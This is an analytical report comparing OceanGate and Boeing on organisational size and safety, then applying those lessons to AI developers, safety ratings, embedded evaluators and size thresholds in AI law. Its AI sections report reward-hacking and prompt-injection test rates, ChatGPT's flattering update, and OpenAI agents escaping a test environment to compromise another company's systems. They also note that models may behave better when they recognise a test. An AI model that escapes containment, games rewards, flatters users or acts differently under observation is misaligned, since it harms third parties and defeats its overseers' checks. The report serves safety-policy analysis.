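| Last warning | The bang and changed strain readings in July 2022 | The Lion Air crash in October 2018 |
| Response | More dives | A reminder to pilots while Boeing worked on new software |

The two companies differed most in what happened to safety information. At OceanGate, bad news reached the top quickly because a director with a concern could speak to the chief executive the same week. The chief executive then rejected it, and nobody else in the company had the power to make him act on it. At Boeing, the people who made MCAS stronger, those who had rated its hazards and those who wrote the manual worked in different groups, so a test pilot's result could stay in one part of the company while another relied on the opposite assumption.

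These differences plausibly come from size. The Canadian board observes that power in a small company often lies with an owner who has a large personal and financial stake in the product, and that such a company has few experts to consult. It adds that the company can still be safe if the owner listens to people who disagree. In a company of 150,000 people, no one person can follow every design decision, so somebody has to be responsible for bringing the information together.

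The two companies' failures partly overlapped. Boeing's managers also rejected concerns that did reach them, and OceanGate also lost knowledge, because each new director of engineering took over work that the last one had understood. But a remedy for one company might have done little for the other. OceanGate needed an outsider with the power to stop its dives. The FAA already had similar power over Boeing's aircraft, but it needed accurate information and enough independent specialists to use that information.

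OceanGate had a short chain of command but still did not respond to warnings, and Boeing let one faulty sensor endanger an airliner even though it had thousands of engineers. One example is enough to show that a particular kind of failure is possible, so these cases show that an organisation's size alone, whether small or large, does not guarantee reliability.

Two examples cannot show how often small or large developers fail in these ways. *Titan* failed on one of about 14 dives towards the wreck of the *Titanic*, while the 737 MAX had crashed twice in several hundred thousand flights when regulators grounded it. *Titan* was roughly ten thousand times as dangerous per trip, but a dive to 3,840 metres is not comparable to a scheduled flight. The MAX did much more harm in total because Boeing had delivered nearly 400 planes with the same flaw.

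A fair comparison would also need to include developers that had no accident. A researcher could find one disaster at a small developer and one at a large developer whether small developers had disasters ten times as often as large ones or a tenth as often.

### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the Space Shuttle lost in 1986, the sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed that organisations come to accept danger through what she called the normalisation of deviance. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives. Engineers notice that something is not behaving as designed, investigate, decide that the risk is acceptable and go ahead. When nothing bad happens, they come to see the deviation as normal and judge the next, slightly larger one against this new standard.

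The Transportation Safety Board of Canada describes a similar process, which it calls drift into failure and connects with a shortage of money, staff or equipment. People can easily measure what a shortcut saves but not how much it reduces safety. If the shortcut works, they conclude that it was safe. They also tend to judge each change by its immediate result rather than by how far the organisation has moved from its original design.

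Parts of the *Titan* story fit this well. To save time, OceanGate secured the front dome with only four of its 18 bolts, and stopped doing so only after the dome came off during a launch in 2021. After the bang on dive 80, two more successful dives to the wreck could easily have made the hull seem sound.

But in Vaughan's account, the people closest to the work sincerely come to agree that a risk is acceptable. At OceanGate, several of the best-qualified people never agreed, and they left or lost their jobs. Their departures may have had a similar effect, because the remaining staff had less reason to doubt the design and less expertise with which to question it. The Canadian board blames groupthink, a pressure to agree that discourages people from considering alternatives, and found that OceanGate tended to disregard information that contradicted its assumptions.

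The theory explains less about the 737 MAX. Before the first crash, there had been no long series of MCAS malfunctions in service for Boeing to get used to. The original mistake was to rely on an untested assumption about pilots and not to review it properly when MCAS became more powerful. The theory fits the months between the crashes better, because Boeing and the FAA had a clear sign of danger, analysed it and accepted the risk for a limited time. However, this was a single decision rather than a gradual decline in standards over many years.

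Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", fits Boeing much better. This is Vaughan's term for how specialisation, hierarchy and paperwork can keep information from people who need it, even if nobody is trying to hide it. The problem is likely to get worse as an organisation grows. It cannot fully explain the MAX, though, because Boeing also chose to omit some information. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the five main factors in the House report, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote.

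### Commercial pressure and weak oversight

Both companies were under commercial pressure and lacked an effective outside check on the part that failed, and these factors may matter more than size.

Both OceanGate and Boeing were under pressure to finish on time, though Boeing was far richer. OceanGate sometimes asked employees to defer their pay. It charged up to $250,000 for a place on a dive and gave customers who cancelled credit towards a future dive instead of a refund, so each delay added to the number of customers waiting. Boeing was competing with a fuel-efficient new Airbus, and the House committee cited a countdown clock for the MAX programme in its account of production pressure.

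The companies escaped effective oversight in different ways. OceanGate stayed outside the rules by not registering *Titan* in any country, calling it experimental and calling its passengers "mission specialists". Boeing went through certification, and both it and the FAA suggested afterwards that the process had complied with the rules. The House committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. As with Cutter's vaccine, the developer had apparently met the official requirements and still sold a dangerous product.

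Each company had also made a safer choice on another product, which is good evidence against size as the main cause. OceanGate kept another of its submersibles, *Antipodes*, classed by the American Bureau of Shipping for as long as it owned the vessel. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, built for a military tanker, used two angle-of-attack sensors. However, outside parties had influenced both of the safer products. *Antipodes* was already classed when OceanGate acquired it, and the tanker's military customer had its own requirements.

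Pressure and weak oversight are not proven causes either. Many companies face tight deadlines without having a fatal accident, and a study of two disasters cannot show how many. But the other deep-diving submersibles offer some evidence that oversight matters. All nine that could reach 4,000 metres in 2023 had been either reviewed by a classification society or held to a military standard. They also had more conventional hulls, so their safety may be due as much to design as to review, although a reviewer would probably have questioned *Titan*'s design.

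Size can affect how a developer avoids scrutiny. Boeing was large enough to have its own certification unit and to know more about its product than the regulator did. *Titan* was easy to overlook because it was about four gross tons, and Canada's system for inspecting foreign ships concentrates on those above 500. It also arrived on the deck of a Canadian ship or under tow, so it never appeared on the list that inspectors used to set their priorities. The Canadian board has recommended that officials choose which vessels to inspect, including unregistered ones, by the risk they pose.

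## AI companies: size, checking and safety record

The companies that develop the most capable AI models differ greatly in size but make similar products, as the polio vaccine manufacturers did. Unlike those manufacturers, they have no common production method or required set of tests, and nobody has measured how much harm each company's product has done. The evidence is mainly ratings of their safety practices, tests of their models and reports of individual incidents.

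### How large the developers are

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, takes this figure from the company's filing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to a push to sell to businesses. A company that hires mostly sales staff can nearly double in size without adding many people who build or check its models.

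Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud and Meta's AI division belong to companies with tens of thousands of employees or more, most of whom do not develop AI models. These developers are the largest by total company headcount, but some might be smaller than OpenAI by the number of people who work on models. DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France are much smaller companies.

Information about safety staff is even scarcer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, the American company that makes the chatbot Grok. It reports two layers of safety work at Alibaba, one in the team that makes its Qwen models and one in the company's security team, but does not say how many people work in either. RAND compared ordinary workplaces by their number of safety staff, but nobody can do the same for AI developers without these figures.

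### Ratings of safety practice

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. An overall score of 4.0 would be an A. The table gives the results overall and for four of the six areas the experts graded.

| Developer | Overall score and grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
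|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | D- |

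Size does not explain this order well. Anthropic scored twice as high as Meta, a far larger American company. In China, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had almost identical scores, although they differ enormously in size.

Company age fits the grades somewhat better than size does. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023 and are the youngest of the nine. They come from three different continents, so country is unlikely to be the main reason. But it is easy to find some pattern among nine companies after seeing the results. Anthropic also came first, although it is younger than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

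The three leaders also make some of the most capable models. A company with a more capable model has more dangers to test for, more revenue to pay for testing and more attention from governments. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to national regulation rather than to their own initiative.

One graded area is safety frameworks, documents in which a company describes the dangers it will test for and the safeguards it will use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fairly full ones. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published none. The institute advises Mistral to publish a full one. The published frameworks often lack measurable limits and independent audits.

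Some AI companies leave it unclear who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, outsiders cannot tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure that connects a failed test to the decision to release a model. This weakness isn't confined to companies of one size. OceanGate had it too, because only the chief executive could stop a dive.

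The index measures what companies disclose about their practices, not how often they make dangerous errors. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire. These companies had the four lowest scores. They may have had little to report, or their scores may be low partly because they did not reply. A small company may also have no staff to spare for questionnaires. Mistral said the index does not suit its way of developing models, which it lets anyone download and modify.

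The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how closely they agreed. A company could score well by publishing good procedures that its staff ignore, as OceanGate's staff did. The grades would be more useful if somebody had shown that companies with higher grades later had fewer serious failures.

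### Tests of the models

Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring an error rate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 tests that the start-up Gray Swan released in December 2026. One measures how often a model reward hacks, meaning that it exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

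Another test measures how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. A model from Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, did worst, at 94.3%.

A large company can therefore make a very vulnerable model, and the same company can rank near the top on one test and near the bottom on another. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. Nvidia and several smaller Chinese developers release open-weight models, so an apparent difference between large and small developers could easily be due to open release rather than size. The tests also cover only failures that Gray Swan thought to look for.

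### Errors that companies have admitted

Developers of very different sizes have released products with faults that their checks missed. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after the chatbot depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

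In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said new training signals, including users' thumbs-up ratings, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. None of its release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its measurements and user trials looked good.

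The following month, xAI's Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the normal review. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database accessible on the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, and DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem.

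Google and OpenAI had checked their products, but their requirements did not cover the problems that occurred. xAI and DeepSeek, which were younger companies, had lapses that an ordinary second check should have caught. One might expect this difference between experienced and inexperienced developers, but four incidents chosen from many are not enough to establish it.

AI systems are often designed to measure the wrong thing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used in the United States to select patients for extra care. It estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their past treatment. Because Black patients there receive less expensive care for the same conditions, the system underestimated their needs. Its developers had been specifically concerned about bias but did not realise that their measure would cause it.

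OpenAI had a more alarming failure in July 2026, known as the Hugging Face incident after a company that hosts AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating combined several security flaws to escape their test environment and compromised another company's working systems. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on the incident. The danger arose during evaluation, before any release, so a rule that covered only released models would have applied too late.

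### Why incident reports do not give error rates

Reported incidents are a poor measure of errors because companies differ in how many they notice and how many they publish. Suppose two developers each have 40 serious incidents in a year. One notices 30 and publishes 20, while the other notices ten and publishes two. Published reports would then make the more careful developer appear ten times as dangerous.

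Large companies may also have to disclose more. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the first risk listed in Anthropic's filing to investors is that its models have behaved in unintended ways, including harmful actions that nobody requested. A small private company does not have to file such a document.

The number of opportunities for error is just as hard to establish. Rocket failures can be counted per launch, but an AI company's errors could be counted per training run, per release, per conversation or per task, and few of these numbers are public. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can cover all the ways a general-purpose model might fail, because people can give it an effectively unlimited variety of inputs. A low failure rate on a test may therefore be a poor guide to how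 often the model will fail in a new use. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

### Whether an AI company can be a high-reliability organisation

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that when a mistake could be catastrophic, an AI system and the people who use it must together work as a high-reliability organisation. He argued that if the people cannot achieve this, they should not use the system.

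Dietterich uses face recognition as an example. In 15 trials at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also gave 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Staff in a control room could make such a system safe by checking each alarm before acting. But an officer who sees a false alarm on a body camera while facing someone who may be armed has no time to check it. So the same software can be acceptable in one organisation and dangerous in another, whatever the size of its developer.

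AI developers lack the stable, well-understood technology that helped aircraft carriers, because their models change every few months and nobody fully understands how they work. Developers can still adopt some of the carriers' habits, such as letting any employee halt a dangerous test. Dietterich also recommends treating a long period without failures as a reason to look harder for problems.

These habits are harder to adopt than to write down. People are reluctant to follow precautions that slow their work when they can't see the danger, and an AI company may go years without a serious accident to remind them of it. Hospital staff, by contrast, see the patients they have harmed. Managers can also pursue only a few priorities at once. If a careful culture is low on a company's list, they will probably sacrifice it whenever it conflicts with a higher priority.

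Pausing development is particularly hard. Researchers with nothing to do may fear for their jobs or leave for a competitor that has not paused, so a company needs to decide in advance what its staff will do in the meantime. It also needs employees who understand why it is pausing. A small company has fewer people to persuade and can form good habits before it grows, while a large one may have to change the habits of thousands of people.

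But a small team does not have this culture merely because its members are honest, capable and worried about AI, or because they have a good record at less hazardous work. People who run a website can sensibly release changes quickly and fix whatever breaks, since a few hours of trouble do little harm. If the same people started to train powerful AI models, those habits would be dangerous, even though the people would be as trustworthy as before.

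An AI company with thousands of employees can accept a short, planned delay. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Smaller-scale research continued. Pausing indefinitely while competitors caught up would be much harder.

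### Do AI companies drift towards failure?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are already drifting as NASA, the nuclear industry and Boeing did before their accidents. They identify four causes in the earlier cases and find all four in AI:

- Production pressure: companies are racing each other, and the United States is racing China, so people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous.
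- False assurance from past success: each model that causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one.
- Structural secrecy: safety staff and the people who decide on releases work in different parts of the company, so warnings may not reach the people who could act on them.
- Weak independent oversight: the companies write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing certified parts of its own aircraft.

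Only structural secrecy clearly gets worse with size. A start-up may feel more production pressure than a large company because it has less money, and it can be just as reassured by past success. Barkett and colleagues also stress AI companies' inexperience. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had been making the 737 for five decades, while none of the leading AI laboratories is much more than a decade old.

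The best evidence for drift comes from the Future of Life Institute, which reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

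A company may also change a promise because it has learned something. Barkett and colleagues suggest that companies that are learning should revise their rules when new safety evidence appears, while those that are drifting should relax them when competitors move ahead. Some of the weakened pledges do depend on what competitors do, which fits drift. However, a company could reasonably conclude that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. That would be an open change of policy rather than the gradual normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan described. The same companies have also published fuller safety frameworks, which would be unexpected if they were simply drifting.

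There are other objections to the comparison, several of which Barkett and colleagues raise. They chose three cases that ended in disaster, so the comparison cannot show how often drift leads to an accident. Engineers can measure the erosion of a rubber seal, but people often disagree about whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning sign. The AI field also has hardly any normal standards, which makes it difficult to identify a departure from them. AI companies are more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing was. Many employ safety researchers, and some warn the public about their own products. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the pressures stay the same, but admit that this is hard to verify.

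Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate the differences between AI and older technologies. They argue that accidents come from the interaction of people, incentives and machines, and that AI companies already show familiar warning signs, such as constant rush and a reluctance to hear bad news. They recommend senior safety posts and rewards for habitual critics. These measures are sensible whether or not the companies are drifting into unsafe practices.

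### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Independent checks of AI safety work are still rare. In a pilot study of ten research papers on alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the system. The sample is small and one person assessed it, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing any such check is only 28%.

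Two companies have recently given outsiders much closer access. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, described this as "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

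Such evaluators can see unreleased models and internal discussions. They work for separate organisations, so they are more independent than the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. But METR has no legal powers, unlike the regulators that employ bank examiners, and a company that has invited evaluators in can presumably ask them to leave. Six people also can't follow the work of 5,300, so they need to know where to look, and the FAA did not know this in the case of MCAS.

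METR works at both companies, which may help it recognise a problem at one that it has seen at the other. But if METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it could miss it at both. The other three evaluators reduce this risk at OpenAI if they look for different problems.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why the rules for talking to evaluators matter. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. One reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with the evaluator METR. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals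 had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company has good reason to protect its secrets, especially those that could help someone misuse its models. But evaluators depend on employees to tell them what to examine. If employees think that speaking honestly could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, even if the company never intended this. Clear written rules about what employees may tell evaluators would protect them as well as the company's secrets.

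Anthropic also has a board-level check. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and generally elect most of its directors. thezvi doubts the trust would do much for safety, writing that the founders and employees together can overrule it and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

### When AI agents do the work

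An AI company's headcount increasingly understates how much it does, because AI agents now do much of the work. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint. The average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

More code probably creates more opportunities for error. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer made 100 consequential decisions a year and got 1% of them wrong, and that reviewers missed 30% of the errors. On average, 0.3 errors a year would go uncaught. With 45 times as many decisions and the same rates, 13.5 would go uncaught. To bring the number back to 0.3, the checks could miss only about 0.7% of errors.

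People cannot achieve this by reading more carefully, because they would have only a forty-fifth as much time for each line. A company will therefore want AI models to check the code as well. But errors can spread through teams of agents. Also, if a fifth of the errors that one reviewer misses are errors that all the models miss, even ten checks would let through about 6% of errors, or 2.7 a year.

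This example is probably too pessimistic, since much of the extra code may be unimportant and a good model may make fewer mistakes than a person. Agents can also run tests that engineers never had time for. Whether a company becomes safer depends on whether its checking keeps up with its output, which neither its headcount nor the amount of code it writes measures.

Agents also weaken the connection between a developer's size and the danger it can create. If a start-up with 30 engineers achieved the same increase in code per engineer as Anthropic, it would produce as much code as 1,350 engineers working at Anthropic's 2024 pace. It would have many of a large organisation's opportunities for error but only 30 people to notice mistakes. A law that exempts developers with few employees would still exempt it.

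## AI laws that exempt small developers, and the alternatives

The main AI safety laws set their thresholds by the amount of computation that went into a model, and the American ones also by the developer's revenue. They do not count employees. Lawmakers measure computation in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplications. A start-up with 30 engineers would be covered if it trained a big enough model, but the strictest American duties would not apply until it had large revenue.

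### How current laws use size

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has two levels. The lower one covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using 10²⁶ operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and must not punish certain employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

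The higher level adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The clause that sets fines of up to $1 million per violation covers only these large developers, so smaller developers, which must also report incidents, cannot be fined under it for failing to do so.

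The revenue test applies to the whole company. The official definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes affiliates, and *More on SB 53* points out that revenue unrelated to AI also counts. An AI team of 50 people inside a supermarket chain could therefore be part of a "large" developer, while an independent team of 50 with an equally powerful model would not.

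New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had cost at least $100 million in computation, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The Act also covered distilled models, which learn from the answers of a larger model and so need much less computation. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law is the only one of the three state laws to require a yearly independent audit, though only for large developers.

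The EU AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses a systemic risk. The developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and officials can also designate a model below the threshold. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) mention in *Catastrophic Liability* that the Act has simpler requirements for small and medium-sized companies. The Act therefore still covers a small firm with a powerful model, but the firm may find it easier to comply.

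| Law | Models covered | Where the strictest duties begin | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Signed on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
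| EU AI Act | At least 10²³ operations, for basic duties | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by officials | Enforcement scheduled to begin in August 2026 |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirmed in October that all three state laws had passed, but they may not last in their present form. A federal order of December 2025 discourages states from regulating AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Two members of Congress have also proposed a three-year ban on state regulation of AI development (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Their draft would keep the $500 million threshold and require audits every six months. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes federal legislation as unlikely in the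 near term.

California may also change which companies its law covers. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices that California still has to make.

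So far the laws affect few developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified three models above 10²⁶ operations by May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because companies often keep this information secret. Maldonado cites Epoch's projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

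### Why lawmakers exempt small developers

The most obvious reason for exempting small developers is the cost of compliance. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold to SB 53, initially $100 million, it said it wanted to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Compliance, like outside assessments of safety systems, is proportionally more expensive for a small company. If it cost $3 million a year, it would take 15% of a company's revenue of $20 million, but only 0.03% of a revenue of $10 billion.

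A second reason is competition. If only rich companies can afford to comply, the rules may protect them from new rivals. Customers would then have fewer choices, and a mistake by one of the remaining companies could affect more of the economy.

A developer's size can also be a proxy for the capability of its models. Training the most capable models has been extremely expensive, so a rule for the largest developers covers most of the models that might help someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt to cover these models while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems. Such a rule also lets officials concentrate on a few companies, which is useful because governments employ few people who understand how AI developers work.

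None of these arguments depends on small developers being more careful. The first two would hold even if small developers had twice as many accidents. The third is about safety, but it holds only while a model's capability depends on how much its developer spent.

The link between computation and capability is weakening. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years, which is below even the European threshold. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones lawmakers meant to cover, while catching many ordinary models whose developers still used a lot of computation.

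### Regulating the company or the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that safety rules should cover large developers as companies instead of covering particular models. They suggest, for example, a rule for any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

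Their first argument is that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more time to work on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, although OpenAI almost certainly used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train it.

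They also point to dangers that inspecting a single model would not reveal. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. Two of its models might be fairly safe separately but dangerous together, for instance if one can act independently and the other knows how to make biological weapons.

A company is also easier to define than a model. Developers constantly adjust their models and connect them to other software, so a law about models has to define when an adjusted model becomes a new one. A law about companies could require each developer to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, whatever it called its products.

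Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if it is run badly. They can approve a drug as a product, since it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI companies are more like banks in this respect, because they keep changing their models and have to respond to new kinds of attack after release.

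The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz prefers a threshold based on revenue. It has a financial interest, because it manages funds that invest in technology start-ups, which such a threshold would exempt. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) set out the firm's case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They argue partly that nobody can say what a model cost, and estimate that as much as 90% of the true cost comes before the final training run. They also describe a model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's models on the output of DeepSeek's own model. The final step probably cost less than $1,000, but the research behind the two models may have cost about $1 billion. Under a rule based on cost, the figure for this model could therefore vary by a factor of a million, depending on which costs are counted.

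Revenue is much easier to measure, and a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. But revenue indicates whether a developer can pay for safety work, not whether its models need it. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors and spend it all on training before it sold anything. It would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold but have no revenue. Its models could still cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a test in July 2026.

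The size of an exemption threshold can matter more than what it measures. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal to set the threshold at $100 billion in revenue, which they think would still separate start-ups from larger companies. CSIS reports that xAI and OpenAI expected revenues in the billions, so this threshold would probably exempt both for now.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, distinguishes four things that a threshold can measure. They differ in how early a developer can know whether a rule will apply to it:

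| What the threshold measures | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Employees or revenue | Before training | Misses small developers with powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Computation | Before training, approximately | Does not track risk closely |
| The model's properties | Score on a test of hacking ability | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
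| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | The developer of an openly released model may not know |

The report recommends choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose, such as a revenue limit to help start-ups or a test of dangerous abilities to prevent misuse. It warns against relying on general measures of company size, because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. It also warns that a rule may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, which it says happened with an earlier AI policy in New York.

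SB 53 combines the approaches. It covers developers that train a model with enough computation, and it sets stricter duties for those with higher revenue. Many of the duties concern the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a similar mixture as a sensible intermediate step.

### When a small developer has a dangerous model

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that covered large AI models. He warned that small, specialised models might be at least as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also reserves its strictest duties for large developers, though those duties are much lighter than SB 1047's.

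CCIA, a technology trade association, makes the same objection to SB 53, arguing that small organisations can develop models with similar capabilities and risks. It represents large technology companies, which would benefit if their smaller rivals had to follow the same rules. Both sides have supporters with money at stake, so the objection has to be judged on its merits.

There is fairly good evidence that small developers can build capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can develop very influential models. Distillation and other methods of shrinking a model let a developer reproduce much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal would not deal adequately with dangerous models if many smaller developers could make them, and say they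 have no very good answer to this problem.

Laws that exempt small developers are partly defensible because, even if dangerous abilities spread, the largest developers will probably reach new ones first. Supervising them closely would warn society about what smaller developers may soon be able to do, leaving time to protect hospitals, power grids and other important systems. This defence depends on how long smaller developers take to catch up. Several years of warning would be useful, but a few months might be less time than it takes to pass a law.

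The European system can respond faster than California's because EU officials can designate a smaller model directly. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required the state's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but only the legislature could then have brought them under the law. The final version dropped the reporting requirement.

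A bill in Michigan uses lower cost thresholds. It would cover developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for a model and more than $100 million on computation for all their models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the aim is to include companies like DeepSeek, whose final training run may be cheap but follows many expensive experiments. The bill would not cover a developer that keeps its spending low by starting from somebody else's model.

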